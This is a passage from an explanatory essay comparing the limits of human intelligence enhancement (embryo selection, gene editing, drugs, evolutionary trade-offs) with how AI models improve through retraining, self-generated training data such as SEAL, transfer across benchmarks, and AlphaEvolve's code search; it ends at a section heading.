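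This would be the closest human equivalent of Good's loop, but only a partial one. In Good's argument, each new machine helps design the next, while the embryos would contribute only their DNA. Every round would depend on a polygenic score that researchers had estimated beforehand in ordinary people. The score would become less accurate as DNA blocks broke up and recombined, because variants with no effect of their own would separate from the ones that matter. The laboratory could therefore complete ten rounds without learning whether any of them had worked. Nobody knows, also, whether small effects would keep adding up in people with far more favorable variants than anyone has had.

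### Why nobody has edited many genes

Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly instead of selecting among embryos. Tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repairs alter it. To raise IQ this way, scientists would have to know which variants cause differences in IQ. Branwen estimates that as few as 10% of the variants in a polygenic score may be causal, that a typical variant changes IQ by about 0.2 points, and that an embryo might safely tolerate about five edits. The expected gain is then 5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.1 points. Even if scientists knew every causal variant, the gain would be only 1 point.

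At those rates, a gain of 15 points would require 75 edits with perfect knowledge and 750 without it. Branwen's figures are rough and several years old, and editing has improved. Researchers in 2019 made about 2,600 edits in a single cell, but they made the same edit at many similar sites, which is much easier than making thousands of different ones. Each additional edit also adds to the risk of unintended damage.

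Even a perfectly accurate edit could have unwanted effects, because a single variant often influences several traits. Carmi Lab notes that a genetic tendency toward higher IQ is correlated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. Branwen considers serious side effects unlikely because variants linked to intelligence tend to go with better health overall. That is more reassuring for mild selection among natural embryos than for hundreds of simultaneous changes that have never occurred together naturally. Some variants may also have persisted because they involve trade-offs, as the next section explains.

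Law and ethics have kept researchers from testing whether gene editing can raise human intelligence. Many countries prohibit genetic changes that future generations would inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whose DNA he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. An experiment on intelligence would be harder to defend, because the children would face similar risks without the prospect of avoiding a disease.

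### Failed attempts and missing ones

People who say that humans have tried and failed to improve their own brains often count methods that nobody has attempted. Brain stimulation is a fair example of failure, or at least of very limited success, because researchers have tested it repeatedly in healthy adults. Selecting embryos for IQ has only just begun. Its small expected gain is a forecast based mainly on how little of the difference in people's IQs today's genetic scores explain, and no trial has confirmed or refuted it. Nobody has tried iterated selection or the editing of many genes in humans, because we lack the knowledge, the techniques are immature, and there are sensible limits on experiments with children. The lack of results is therefore not evidence that redesigning the brain would fail to improve it.

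The slowness of human development would be a problem even without the others. According to Branwen, the first baby from an embryo chosen by polygenic scores for several traits was born in mid-2020, and that child will not turn 20 until 2040. Tests in childhood would give earlier hints, but they predict adult ability imperfectly, and early results can mislead, as they did with preschool. A 25-year-old scientist who edited a group of embryos would be 45 before learning how the adults had turned out, and 65 before seeing the results of a second attempt that corrected the first one's mistakes.

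## Why an evolved brain is hard to improve

Drugs, memory games and weak electric currents have done little for healthy, rested adults, and better nutrition has mostly helped people who lacked something. One possible reason is that natural selection has already made the easy improvements. If a small change to the brain made people much more capable without drawbacks, some of our ancestors would probably have been born with it, had more children and passed it on.

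### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, turn this suspicion into a test. Anyone who claims that an enhancement would be very beneficial should be able to answer the question "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They compare evolution to a great engineer, whose car an ordinary mechanic can often repair when a part breaks but would struggle to improve when it already works. For the same reason, a drug that makes healthy people more intelligent should surprise us more than a treatment for an illness.

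There are three kinds of good answer:

- Evolution struck a balance that suited hunter-gatherers, and conditions have since changed (altered trade-offs).
- Evolution could not produce the change, or has not had time to (evolutionary incapacity).
- The change would not have helped our ancestors to have more surviving children, but we value it anyway (value discordance).

If none of these applies, the enhancement may well fail or have a hidden drawback. Even if one does apply, the enhancement can fail for ordinary reasons, and researchers still have to test it.

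The philosophers Powell and Buchanan, in *Breaking evolution's chains*, reject the comparison of evolution to a master engineer and argue that deliberate genetic changes could overcome constraints that evolution cannot. Bostrom and colleagues reply that their test doesn't require evolution to be a good engineer. If we overrate evolution, we will be too suspicious of new enhancements, so one that still passes the test deserves more confidence. The reply is fair, but it also means that failing the test is only weak evidence against a proposal.

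### Food, birth and attention

Energy is the clearest example of a trade-off that has changed since the brain evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day. Our ancestors often went hungry, and anyone whose brain used more energy had to find more food. Most people in rich countries no longer have this problem. Someone whose brain worked better by using 10% more energy would need only about 40 extra kilocalories a day, less than half a banana.

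The brain takes a much larger share of the body's energy in babies than in adults. Bostrom and colleagues put its share of a newborn's metabolism at 60%. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives 87% for newborns and 44% for five-year-olds, citing the same researcher. The figures for newborns may be compatible, because 87% is a share of the energy the body uses at rest and 60% is a share of its total use. However, *Neuroprotective Role of Lactoferrin during Early Brain Development and Injury through Lifespan* describes the values for young children as still unclear. The brain's energy use keeps rising after birth and peaks at about age four or five, according to *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends*. Whatever the exact numbers, parents have to provide a lot of food to fuel a small child's brain.

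A baby's head must also fit through its mother's pelvis. In the standard account, known as the obstetrical dilemma, large brains favor a wide pelvis and walking upright favors a narrow one, which makes human birth difficult.

*Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (2026) found that the fit is even tighter in some smaller primates than in humans. *Humans are not unique* (2026), a review, reports that difficult births are common among placental mammals. Walking upright therefore can't explain difficult births in general, though *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) defends the idea that the human dilemma is real. The tight fit matters more here than its cause.

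The pelvis limits the size of the head at birth, but the brain keeps growing for years afterwards. Evolution could have extended this period of growth, but slower development was much riskier for our ancestors' children than it is today. Cesarean sections have also made large heads less dangerous.

It is less clear how much a bigger brain would help. Bostrom and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability. At that correlation, someone whose brain is one standard deviation (very roughly 10%) larger than average would score 0.4 × 15, or 6 IQ points, above average. A 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and others found a correlation of only 0.24, which reduces the gain to 3.6 points. Both estimates assume that the extra volume causes the whole difference. A large gain from size alone would require a brain far outside the normal range, and nobody knows how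 to grow one safely.

Modern life also demands different things of the brain than the environment it evolved in. A hunter-gatherer who concentrated on one thing for hours might have missed a predator, but an accountant needs that concentration to get much done. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that methylphenidate and amphetamine can help by shifting attention toward sustained focus. This fits the drug trials, in which people on stimulants mostly worked harder or longer.

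### What evolution missed

Evolution works through small changes, and a change that makes an animal less likely to reproduce tends to disappear, even if it is a step toward something much better. Evolution could not have produced some designs at all, such as silicon chips that help our neurons calculate.

The gene variant APOE ε4 illustrates a milder problem. It raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it also makes childhood diarrhea less common and may protect the developing brain. Ideally, people would have the variant only when young. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a future treatment might silence it in later life, which evolution has not done.

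Even a useful mutation spreads slowly. Suppose a variant starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and each copy increases a person's expected number of surviving children by 0.1%. It would take about 9,200 generations to reach a frequency of one half. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, or most of the time our species has existed. Bostrom and colleagues describe this variant as recessive, meaning it helps only people with two copies, but their figure of 9,200 generations fits a variant that helps people with just one. A recessive variant would take about ten million generations.

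Most of the genetic variants that influence IQ have tiny effects, so they probably made very little difference to survival. Natural selection may not have had time to make the helpful ones universal. This is a good explanation for why genetic selection could raise IQ further than evolution has, although today's methods promise only small gains.

### When evolution's goals differ from ours

People can also value an ability that doesn't help them reproduce. Someone with a better long-term memory might enjoy life more or do better work without having more children.

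Bostrom and colleagues think we should still ask why better memory would not have helped our ancestors. They mention the "Doogie" mice, which researchers genetically engineered to have better memories. The mice also became more sensitive to pain, which would probably have been a disadvantage in the wild. A person might accept a drawback like that in exchange for a better memory. We should worry more when nobody can think of a plausible drawback, because one may appear only years later.

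### Focus against flexibility

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that mental abilities involve trade-offs, so more of an ability is not always better. Too much focus, for example, can hurt performance on the many tasks that require us to decide when to stop doing one thing and try another. Scientific American summarizes the paper in *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter*.

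Suppose you are picking berries. Each bush has 100, you pick half of the remaining berries every minute, and it takes two minutes to walk to the next bush.

| Minutes at each bush | Berries picked | Total minutes, with the walk | Berries per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 75 | 4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 6 | 15.6 |

The best plan is to leave after two minutes. A drug that made people stay a minute longer would help someone who usually leaves after one minute, but it would harm someone who already leaves after two. This could produce the same inverted U as in the dopamine research.

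Different abilities can also conflict. People with a high working-memory capacity are better at ignoring distractions, but that can make them miss a warning. In a 2001 experiment by Conway, Cowan and Bunting, only 20% of them noticed their own name in a conversation they were trying to ignore, compared with 65% of people with a low capacity.

If two abilities share a limited resource, improving one beyond the best balance weakens the other by a larger amount. Suppose there are 100 units of the resource, and the score for each ability is the square root of its share. An even split gives each ability a score of 7.1. An 80–20 split raises one score by 1.9, to 8.9, and lowers the other by 2.6, to 4.5. Someone who cares mainly about the first ability might still prefer the uneven split.

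The positive correlations among mental tests seem to contradict this picture. *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) points out that intelligent people also tend to be taller and healthier, and that someone with an IQ of 115 is 20% more likely to reach the age of 76 than someone with an IQ of 100. The essay responds to the biologist PZ Myers, who compared genetic engineering for intelligence to designing a car in which every part, even the seats and steering, serves only speed. If Myers were right, intelligent people should be worse off in other ways.

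These facts could be compatible with trade-offs. A family that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but rich families tend to have both better houses and better cars. Similarly, some people may have brains and bodies that work better overall, perhaps because they carry fewer harmful mutations, and this could hide the trade-offs within each brain.

If harmful mutations are an important part of the explanation, it may be possible to raise most people's intelligence considerably without serious harm. Raising it beyond the natural range could do more harm. *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* gives the example of ten genes that protect the heart, each of which could be traded for more intelligence. Trading one might do little harm, but trading all ten could be dangerous.

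Hills told Scientific American that the Flynn effect supports the idea of trade-offs, because test scores rose mainly in the lower half of the population. The Danish results fit that pattern, but Wai and Putallaz reported in 2011 that scores among the top 5% of American students had risen about as fast as the general population's. Even where low scorers gained most, better schooling and nutrition could explain the gains without any trade-off.

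### The Algernon argument

In discussions of drugs, people often call the evolutionary argument "Algernon's law". Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, named it after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. The mouse becomes much more intelligent after an operation and then declines. The law is that "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage."

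Applied to drugs, the argument goes like this:

1. Most drugs that affect thinking act on chemical systems the brain already has.
2. Mutations can change how strongly those systems work.
3. If such a change made people much more intelligent at no cost to survival or reproduction, it would have spread.
4. Since it has not spread, a drug with the same effect should either do little or have a cost.

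Step 3 is the weakest, because any of the three answers to the evolutionary optimality challenge could explain why a useful change did not spread. JanBrauner (2019) makes this point in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak* and offers two practical counterexamples, iodine and coffee.

The benefits of iodized salt are consistent with Algernon's Law. Iodine is a chemical element, so no mutation could have let people make their own when their food contained too little. *What is Algernon's Law?* uses iodized salt as an example of something human technology can do and evolution cannot. Iodized salt also only repairs a deficit, so its success does not show that we can easily improve a healthy brain.

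Caffeine is a better counterexample. It blocks the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up while we are awake and makes us sleepy, and a mutation could probably have weakened the same signal. But caffeine helps most when people are tired, and it is hardly a major enhancement of intelligence. It can also disrupt sleep. Bostrom and colleagues advise caution about caffeine and modafinil because sleep has important functions that we don't fully understand. Caffeine shows that a simple drug can help, but Yudkowsky's claim covers only enhancements that are both simple and major.

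These examples don't refute the argument, partly because it is so flexible. Its supporters can say that a useless drug confirms it, and that a useful drug must have a drawback nobody has found yet. The small effects of stimulants fit the argument, but they might also be small because nobody designed these drugs to raise intelligence.

The law works better as a rule of thumb, which is how Yudkowsky presents it. People who know about it may be able to get around it, for example by combining changes that would each do harm alone but compensate for one another. Such a combination would be very difficult for evolution to reach one step at a time.

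### Limits that evolution does not explain

Even if an enhancement passed every evolutionary test, researchers would still have to find it and show that it worked.

Researchers cannot directly read or edit the connections that store what a person has learned. Brain scanners typically divide an adult brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, into cubes a few millimeters wide. Each cube can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2024, Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a far more detailed map of about one cubic millimeter of human cortex, containing roughly 150 million connections. To make it, they had to cut tissue removed from a surgical patient into more than 5,000 slices. A whole brain is about a million times larger than the mapped sample. Even with a complete map, researchers would have no way to rewrite chosen connections in a living person, and wouldn't know which ones to change.

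Trials are also slow. Even the knapsack experiment, which tested only single doses, took each volunteer at least three weeks. A drug's long-term effects take years to measure, and changes made before birth take about two decades to assess in adults. Researchers can run trials in parallel, but they must wait for a trial to finish before using its results to design the next one.

Any method that aims to improve the brain permanently also risks lasting harm. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. The operation reduced his seizures, but he could hardly form any new lasting memories for the remaining 55 years of his life, and nobody could restore the tissue he had lost. Drugs are easier to experiment with because their effects usually wear off, but that means their benefits are usually temporary too.

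Finally, nobody can copy an improvement from one person's brain to another's. People can share what they know through books and teaching, but every child still has to learn to read. Even identical twins, who have almost the same genes, must each learn separately. Even if dual n-back training worked, each person would need about eight hours to complete twenty 25-minute sessions, so training a million people would take about eight million hours.

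Pills and genetic methods are partial exceptions. A factory can make the same pill for everyone, and clinics could select for the same gene variants in many embryos, but the results may still vary from person to person, as they did in the knapsack experiment.

These are the main bottlenecks in human enhancement:

| Bottleneck | Human evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Brain chemistry may already be near its best balance | Stimulants raise rested adults' scores by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and some strong performers get worse | Moderate, because poorly suited drugs could give the same result |
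| Abilities compete with one another | People with high working memory more often miss their own name | Limited to a few examples |
| Energy and head size | The brain uses 20% of the body's energy, and babies' heads barely fit through the pelvis | Strong for our ancestors, weaker today |
| Deficits run out | Iodine adds roughly 7 to 10 IQ points where deficiency is severe, with no clear gain where it is mild | Strong |
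| Training gains stay narrow | Working-memory training barely improves other skills in studies with active controls | Strong for short programs |
| Each gene has a tiny effect | Choosing the best of ten embryos should add about 3 IQ points | A forecast that nobody has tested |
| Nobody can edit connections directly | Stimulation affects whole regions and has produced small gains at best | Strong for current tools |
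| Trials are slow | Changes before birth take about 20 years to assess in adults | Strong |
| Some changes are irreversible | Molaison never recovered, and removing lead from children's blood did not raise their test scores | Strong |
| Nobody can copy a brain | Every child has to learn to read from the beginning | Strong |

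## Retraining AI models and how far the gains spread

AI developers can edit, restore and copy a model's weights, but nobody can do this with the connections in a living brain. If these limits on changing the brain kept the gains from human training narrow, the gains from retraining a model should spread further. In some experiments they do, but training a model on one kind of task can also leave its other abilities unchanged or make them worse.

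### How a weight update works

During training, software calculates how fast the model's error changes as each weight changes. It multiplies this slope by a small number called the learning rate to get the amount to shift the weight. Suppose a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01. The software lowers the weight by 0.02, to 0.48, and the error should fall by about 0.04. It adjusts all the weights together in this way, then moves on to the next examples.

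Developers retrain models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Practice also changes a brain a little at a time, but a model's weights are stored in a file, so a developer can save a copy before training and go back to it if the new version is worse. Henry Molaison's surgeon could not undo his operation. A popular method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which the developer can later remove. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA might train two grids of 4,096 by 16, which together hold less than 1% as many numbers.

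The developer can also copy the new file to every computer that runs the model, so thousands of instances gain the skill at once. Copying makes experiments easier too, because researchers can train 15 copies of a model in 15 different ways and keep the best. The untrained original serves as a control that differs from the copies only in the training. Placebo effects are not a concern because the model has no expectations about the training.

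### A model that writes its own training material

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe a system called SEAL, in which a model produces the material for its own weight updates. In the main experiment, a model with about seven billion weights had to learn facts from short passages:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. Zweiger and colleagues call this list a "self-edit".
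2. Software uses LoRA to train a copy of the model on the material.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without being able to see it.
4. The process repeats with five different self-edits for each of 50 passages. The original model then trains on the self-edits that led to the best answers, so that it writes more like them in the next round.

After two rounds, the researchers tested the model on new passages. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly after training on one passage or on 200 passages together.

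| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own implications, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's own implications, after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The difference between the third and last rows matters most for Good's argument because it shows how much the model improved at improving itself. The difference was 7.3 percentage points for one passage and 2.8 for 200. Zweiger and colleagues report diminishing returns after the first two rounds, so the experiment shows no sign of a runaway process.

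Still, it was fast by human standards. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so a round of 250 would take two to three hours even if the researchers ran them one at a time. Zweiger and colleagues consider this slow, because most reinforcement learning can score an answer without retraining a model.

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. It could create more examples by rotating or flipping the grids it was given, and set the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. SEAL raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%, or from 8 to 29 of 40 attempts. But there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones they knew the model could solve with the right training settings. The model learned to choose good settings, which is a much smaller achievement than learning to solve such puzzles in general.

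People still designed most of the process. They supplied the passages, questions and correct answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. But in both studies the model chose only the training data and some settings, and the procedure that turned them into new weights stayed fixed.

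Commercial AI development may already include a looser version of this loop, in which AI systems create or select training data for their successors. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count this as a form of recursive improvement in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, and think it is plausibly happening already.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model stores many skills in the same weights, so an update that helps with one can damage others, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues tested for it by updating a model on one passage after another and repeating the questions about earlier passages after each update. Its scores on the earlier passages fell gradually but did not collapse. The researchers had not tried to prevent forgetting, so the result is a baseline that other methods may improve on.

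Forgetting can be much worse. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used supervised fine-tuning to train Gemma, a Google model, on 40,000 math solutions written by another company's model. Gemma's score fell from 30.5% to 8.9% on a programming test, from 69.3% to 23.9% on a test of following instructions, and from 36.7% to zero on a science test. The zero suggests that the model had stopped answering in the required format, which would be easier to fix than a loss of scientific knowledge.

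Reinforcement learning did less damage in the same study. Cheng and colleagues argue that it reinforces any method that works, while supervised fine-tuning reinforces only the methods in the examples. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was 50 times as high for supervised fine-tuning.

Human memory training has not shown such losses. Its average effect on unrelated tasks was close to zero, whereas retraining can substantially raise or lower a model's other scores. A developer can always restore the model's earlier weights, but that also removes the new skill. To keep the old skills and the new one, the developer has to mix old and new material during training or store a separate set of LoRA weights for each skill.

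### Scores that rise together

The best evidence for broad gains comes from larger training runs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a single number for capability, *C*, and each benchmark a number for difficulty, *D*, and another for slope, *α*. The predicted score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

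A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, should score 23%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 88%.

One number per model predicts real scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

Capability also rises with the logarithm of training compute. To separate this effect from that of better methods, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family used the same methods and data throughout. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 to *C*, which would raise the score of a model at GPT-4's level from 23% to 49% on the made-up benchmark and also raise its scores on other benchmarks. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the estimates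 for the three families range from about 0.28 to 0.46, but no human intervention has produced gains this broad.

This looks like general intelligence (*g*), and several researchers have made the comparison. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, note that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between AI benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calculated that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% in typical human studies.

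These figures exaggerate how general the models' abilities are, because they combine old and new models. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Newer models likewise do better on almost every test, partly because companies train them on almost all kinds of tasks.

A common factor behind scores on different tasks doesn't show that training on one task improves the others. Working memory and reasoning are correlated in people, yet training one does little to improve the other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for the correlation among AI benchmark scores. A single underlying ability may drive all the scores, or companies may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce much the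 same benchmark results.

Some evidence suggests that models have separate abilities. Epoch AI found a weaker second factor, associated with being good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced math. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Krakauer found that the main factor's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after companies began to release models trained to reason at length. But the 64% figure comes from only four models. With so few, the largest factor must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random, so the apparent decline is weak evidence.

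### Training on tasks with checkable answers

To find out whether one kind of training helps with other tasks, researchers have to train a model on that kind alone. Many recent experiments use reinforcement learning on math or programming, where software can check each answer.

Studies conflict on how far the gains from training spread to other kinds of tasks. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) examined models that developers had trained on math, programming or both. On average, these models improved by 11.08% on math and 5.82% on programming, but got 0.27% worse on tasks that depend on specialist knowledge. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that math training helped with new math problems but barely improved programming, and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), math training improved puzzle solving but often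 reduced programming performance.

The starting model seems to make a big difference. Cheng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Gemma and a Chinese model, Qwen, on the same 48,000 math problems. The table shows some of the models' scores, in percent, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 14.0 → 25.2 | 17.4 → 21.8 |
| Programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
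| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |

Both models improved at math, but on four of the other five tests, one model improved while the other got worse. One reason may be that this version of Qwen was a base model, trained to predict text but with little training in answering questions. Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, so Gemma had less to gain from learning to answer questions.

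Most of these tests still have answers that a program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also tested open-ended conversation, where there is no single correct answer. The team trained copies of a small Qwen base model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The source was either a program that checked the final answer or a "reward model", which another team had trained to predict which responses people prefer. For the conversation tests, a separate AI model judged how often the responses beat those of a reference model.

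| Training | Math | Programming | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math prompts, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Math training improved conversation considerably, but its gain was less than half that of chat training on the AlpacaEval benchmark and about 70% on Arena-Hard. Adding more questions with checkable answers did not seem to close the gap, since a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. But chat training improved math and programming about as much as math training did.

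The gap may arise partly because the reward model and the AI judge favor similar responses. With a different judge, it narrowed from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval, but the order stayed the same. Yin and colleagues also found a gap of about 30 points on AlpacaEval with a model twice the size.

Some of the benefit of math training may come from teaching a base model to answer questions properly. That can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 chat conversations lowered the AlpacaEval score to 2.6. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, which have already trained on a wide range of tasks, so it is still unclear how much a finished commercial model would gain.

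### Why the results vary

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation, based on a mathematical model, that resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of common elements. In the model, an AI first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked in training more common, and this preference extends to other problems that the AI represents in a similar way.

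Suppose that before math training, a model facing a new type of problem uses strategy A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. The training rewards A and B equally, so in the extreme case the model abandons C and keeps A and B in the same proportion. If only B works on the new problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 30 ÷ (20 + 30), or 60%. If only C works, the same training causes forgetting, and the chance of success falls from 50% to zero.

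Their measurements partly support this account. An AI model sorted the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. Qwen used an average of 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. But about 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 earlier attempts at the same question. These strategies may have been new to the model, or too rare to show up in so few attempts.

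Giving the models more attempts helps separate these possibilities. On one set of 30 competition problems, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 27 of the 30 at least once and the trained model solved 25. On this set, training made the model more reliable without increasing the number of problems it could eventually solve. On the following year's 30 problems, the trained model solved 25 and the untrained model solved 23. On a harder planning task, training raised the success rate with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model is able to solve, but much of its benefit comes from helping the model use existing abilities more consistently.

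### Narrow and broad capabilities

If training works best where a program can check the answers, AI could become much better at AI research than at most other work. In the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues, AI can speed up its own development as long as its narrow capabilities (those that help improve algorithms) keep growing, even if its broad capabilities (those that raise economic output) grow more slowly.

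Much AI research is easy to check. An agent trying to make a training program faster can change the code, run it and measure the time. A company that asks an AI for advice on strategy may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and even then it won't know what would have happened otherwise. Reinforcement learning therefore gets much more usable feedback from tasks like speeding up a program than from tasks like giving strategic advice.

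Suppose three rounds of research each improve narrow capabilities by 20%, while broad capabilities improve by 20%, then 10%, then 5%. By the end, narrow capabilities have risen by 73% and broad ones by 39%. The slowdown in broad capabilities does not slow the next round of research, because that round depends only on the narrow ones.

Narrow capabilities can still be very impressive. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-assisted proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. There are good ways to check both results. A narrow acceleration could transform mathematics and software while changing work that is harder to check more slowly. Measures of general capability might understate this acceleration, since Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models can score low on its index despite being very capable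 in their own field.

Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a strong simplification. AI research also requires judging which problems are worth pursuing, and agents that are good at raising benchmark scores may be worse at finding major breakthroughs. If so, a lack of broad capabilities would slow the research too. But a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples during use, which could quickly improve the models' broader abilities.

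### How much of the human finding carries over

Training a small model on math made it much better at programming and conversation, and larger training runs improve many abilities together. The near absence of far transfer in human memory training is therefore not a general law of learning. The idea that transfer depends on what two tasks have in common applies better to AI models, though nobody can yet reliably predict which tasks will benefit.

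The comparison with healthy adults also fits some models better than others. A base model is unfinished, so training it is more like sending a child to school than giving an adult a memory game. Gemma is a closer match because it had already learned to follow instructions. It made modest gains in math, while some of its other scores rose and others fell. This is closer to the human pattern, but the evidence comes from only one model.

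Narrow training is a much smaller handicap for AI than for people. If each skill requires separate training, a person soon runs out of time, but a developer can train a model on thousands of skills and copy the result. Training on a mix of skills can also limit forgetting. Yin and colleagues trained a model on half math prompts and half chat prompts with the same reward model. The trained model scored 78.6 on math, close to the best math result, and 54.0 on AlpacaEval, most of the way to the best result there.

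This approach is expensive. Epoch AI argues that if the abilities are separate, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." It also requires suitable training data and a reliable way to score each skill. Reward models can roughly score conversation because people can say which of two replies they prefer. A choice of research direction is much harder to score, because even experts may not know for years whether it was good.

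## AI systems that search for better code and architectures

Retraining changes a model's weights through a procedure that engineers have already chosen. AI systems can also search for improvements beyond the weights, such as a faster training program, better tools for an agent or a different architecture. The closest human equivalent would be redesigning the brain. People can't do that because they have no way to edit the brain's design directly, trials take years, evolution has probably made the easy improvements already, and nobody knows what to change.

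Software is much easier to work on than the human brain. An AI system can edit a program directly and may learn within minutes whether the change helped. It can also find improvements that nobody predicted, if it has a good way to score them.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini language models to improve computer programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop that works roughly like this:

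1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores any solution.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to the Gemini models.
3. The models propose changes to the code.
4. The system runs each new program, and the evaluator checks and scores it.
5. The best programs go into a database as starting points for later rounds. The system discards the rest.

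*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Unlike biological mutations, the changes are not random, because the model was trained on a great deal of existing code.

Google reported several gains:

- A new rule for scheduling work in data centers frees up an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.
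- One of Gemini's kernels, the small programs that carry out core calculations on a chip, became 23% faster. This shortened Gemini's training by 1%.
- Another kernel, which many Transformer models use, became up to 32.5% faster.
- A new method multiplies two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, from 1969, needs 49.

AlphaEvolve could rewrite the code people gave it, including code for training Gemini, but not the problem, the evaluator or the weights of the models that proposed the changes. It sped up a kernel used in training Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. The faster kernel helps to train later versions of Gemini, which can then power AlphaEvolve, so there is a feedback loop, but the small saving makes it weak.

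AlphaEvolve can also require a lot of human work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system in mathematics, experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

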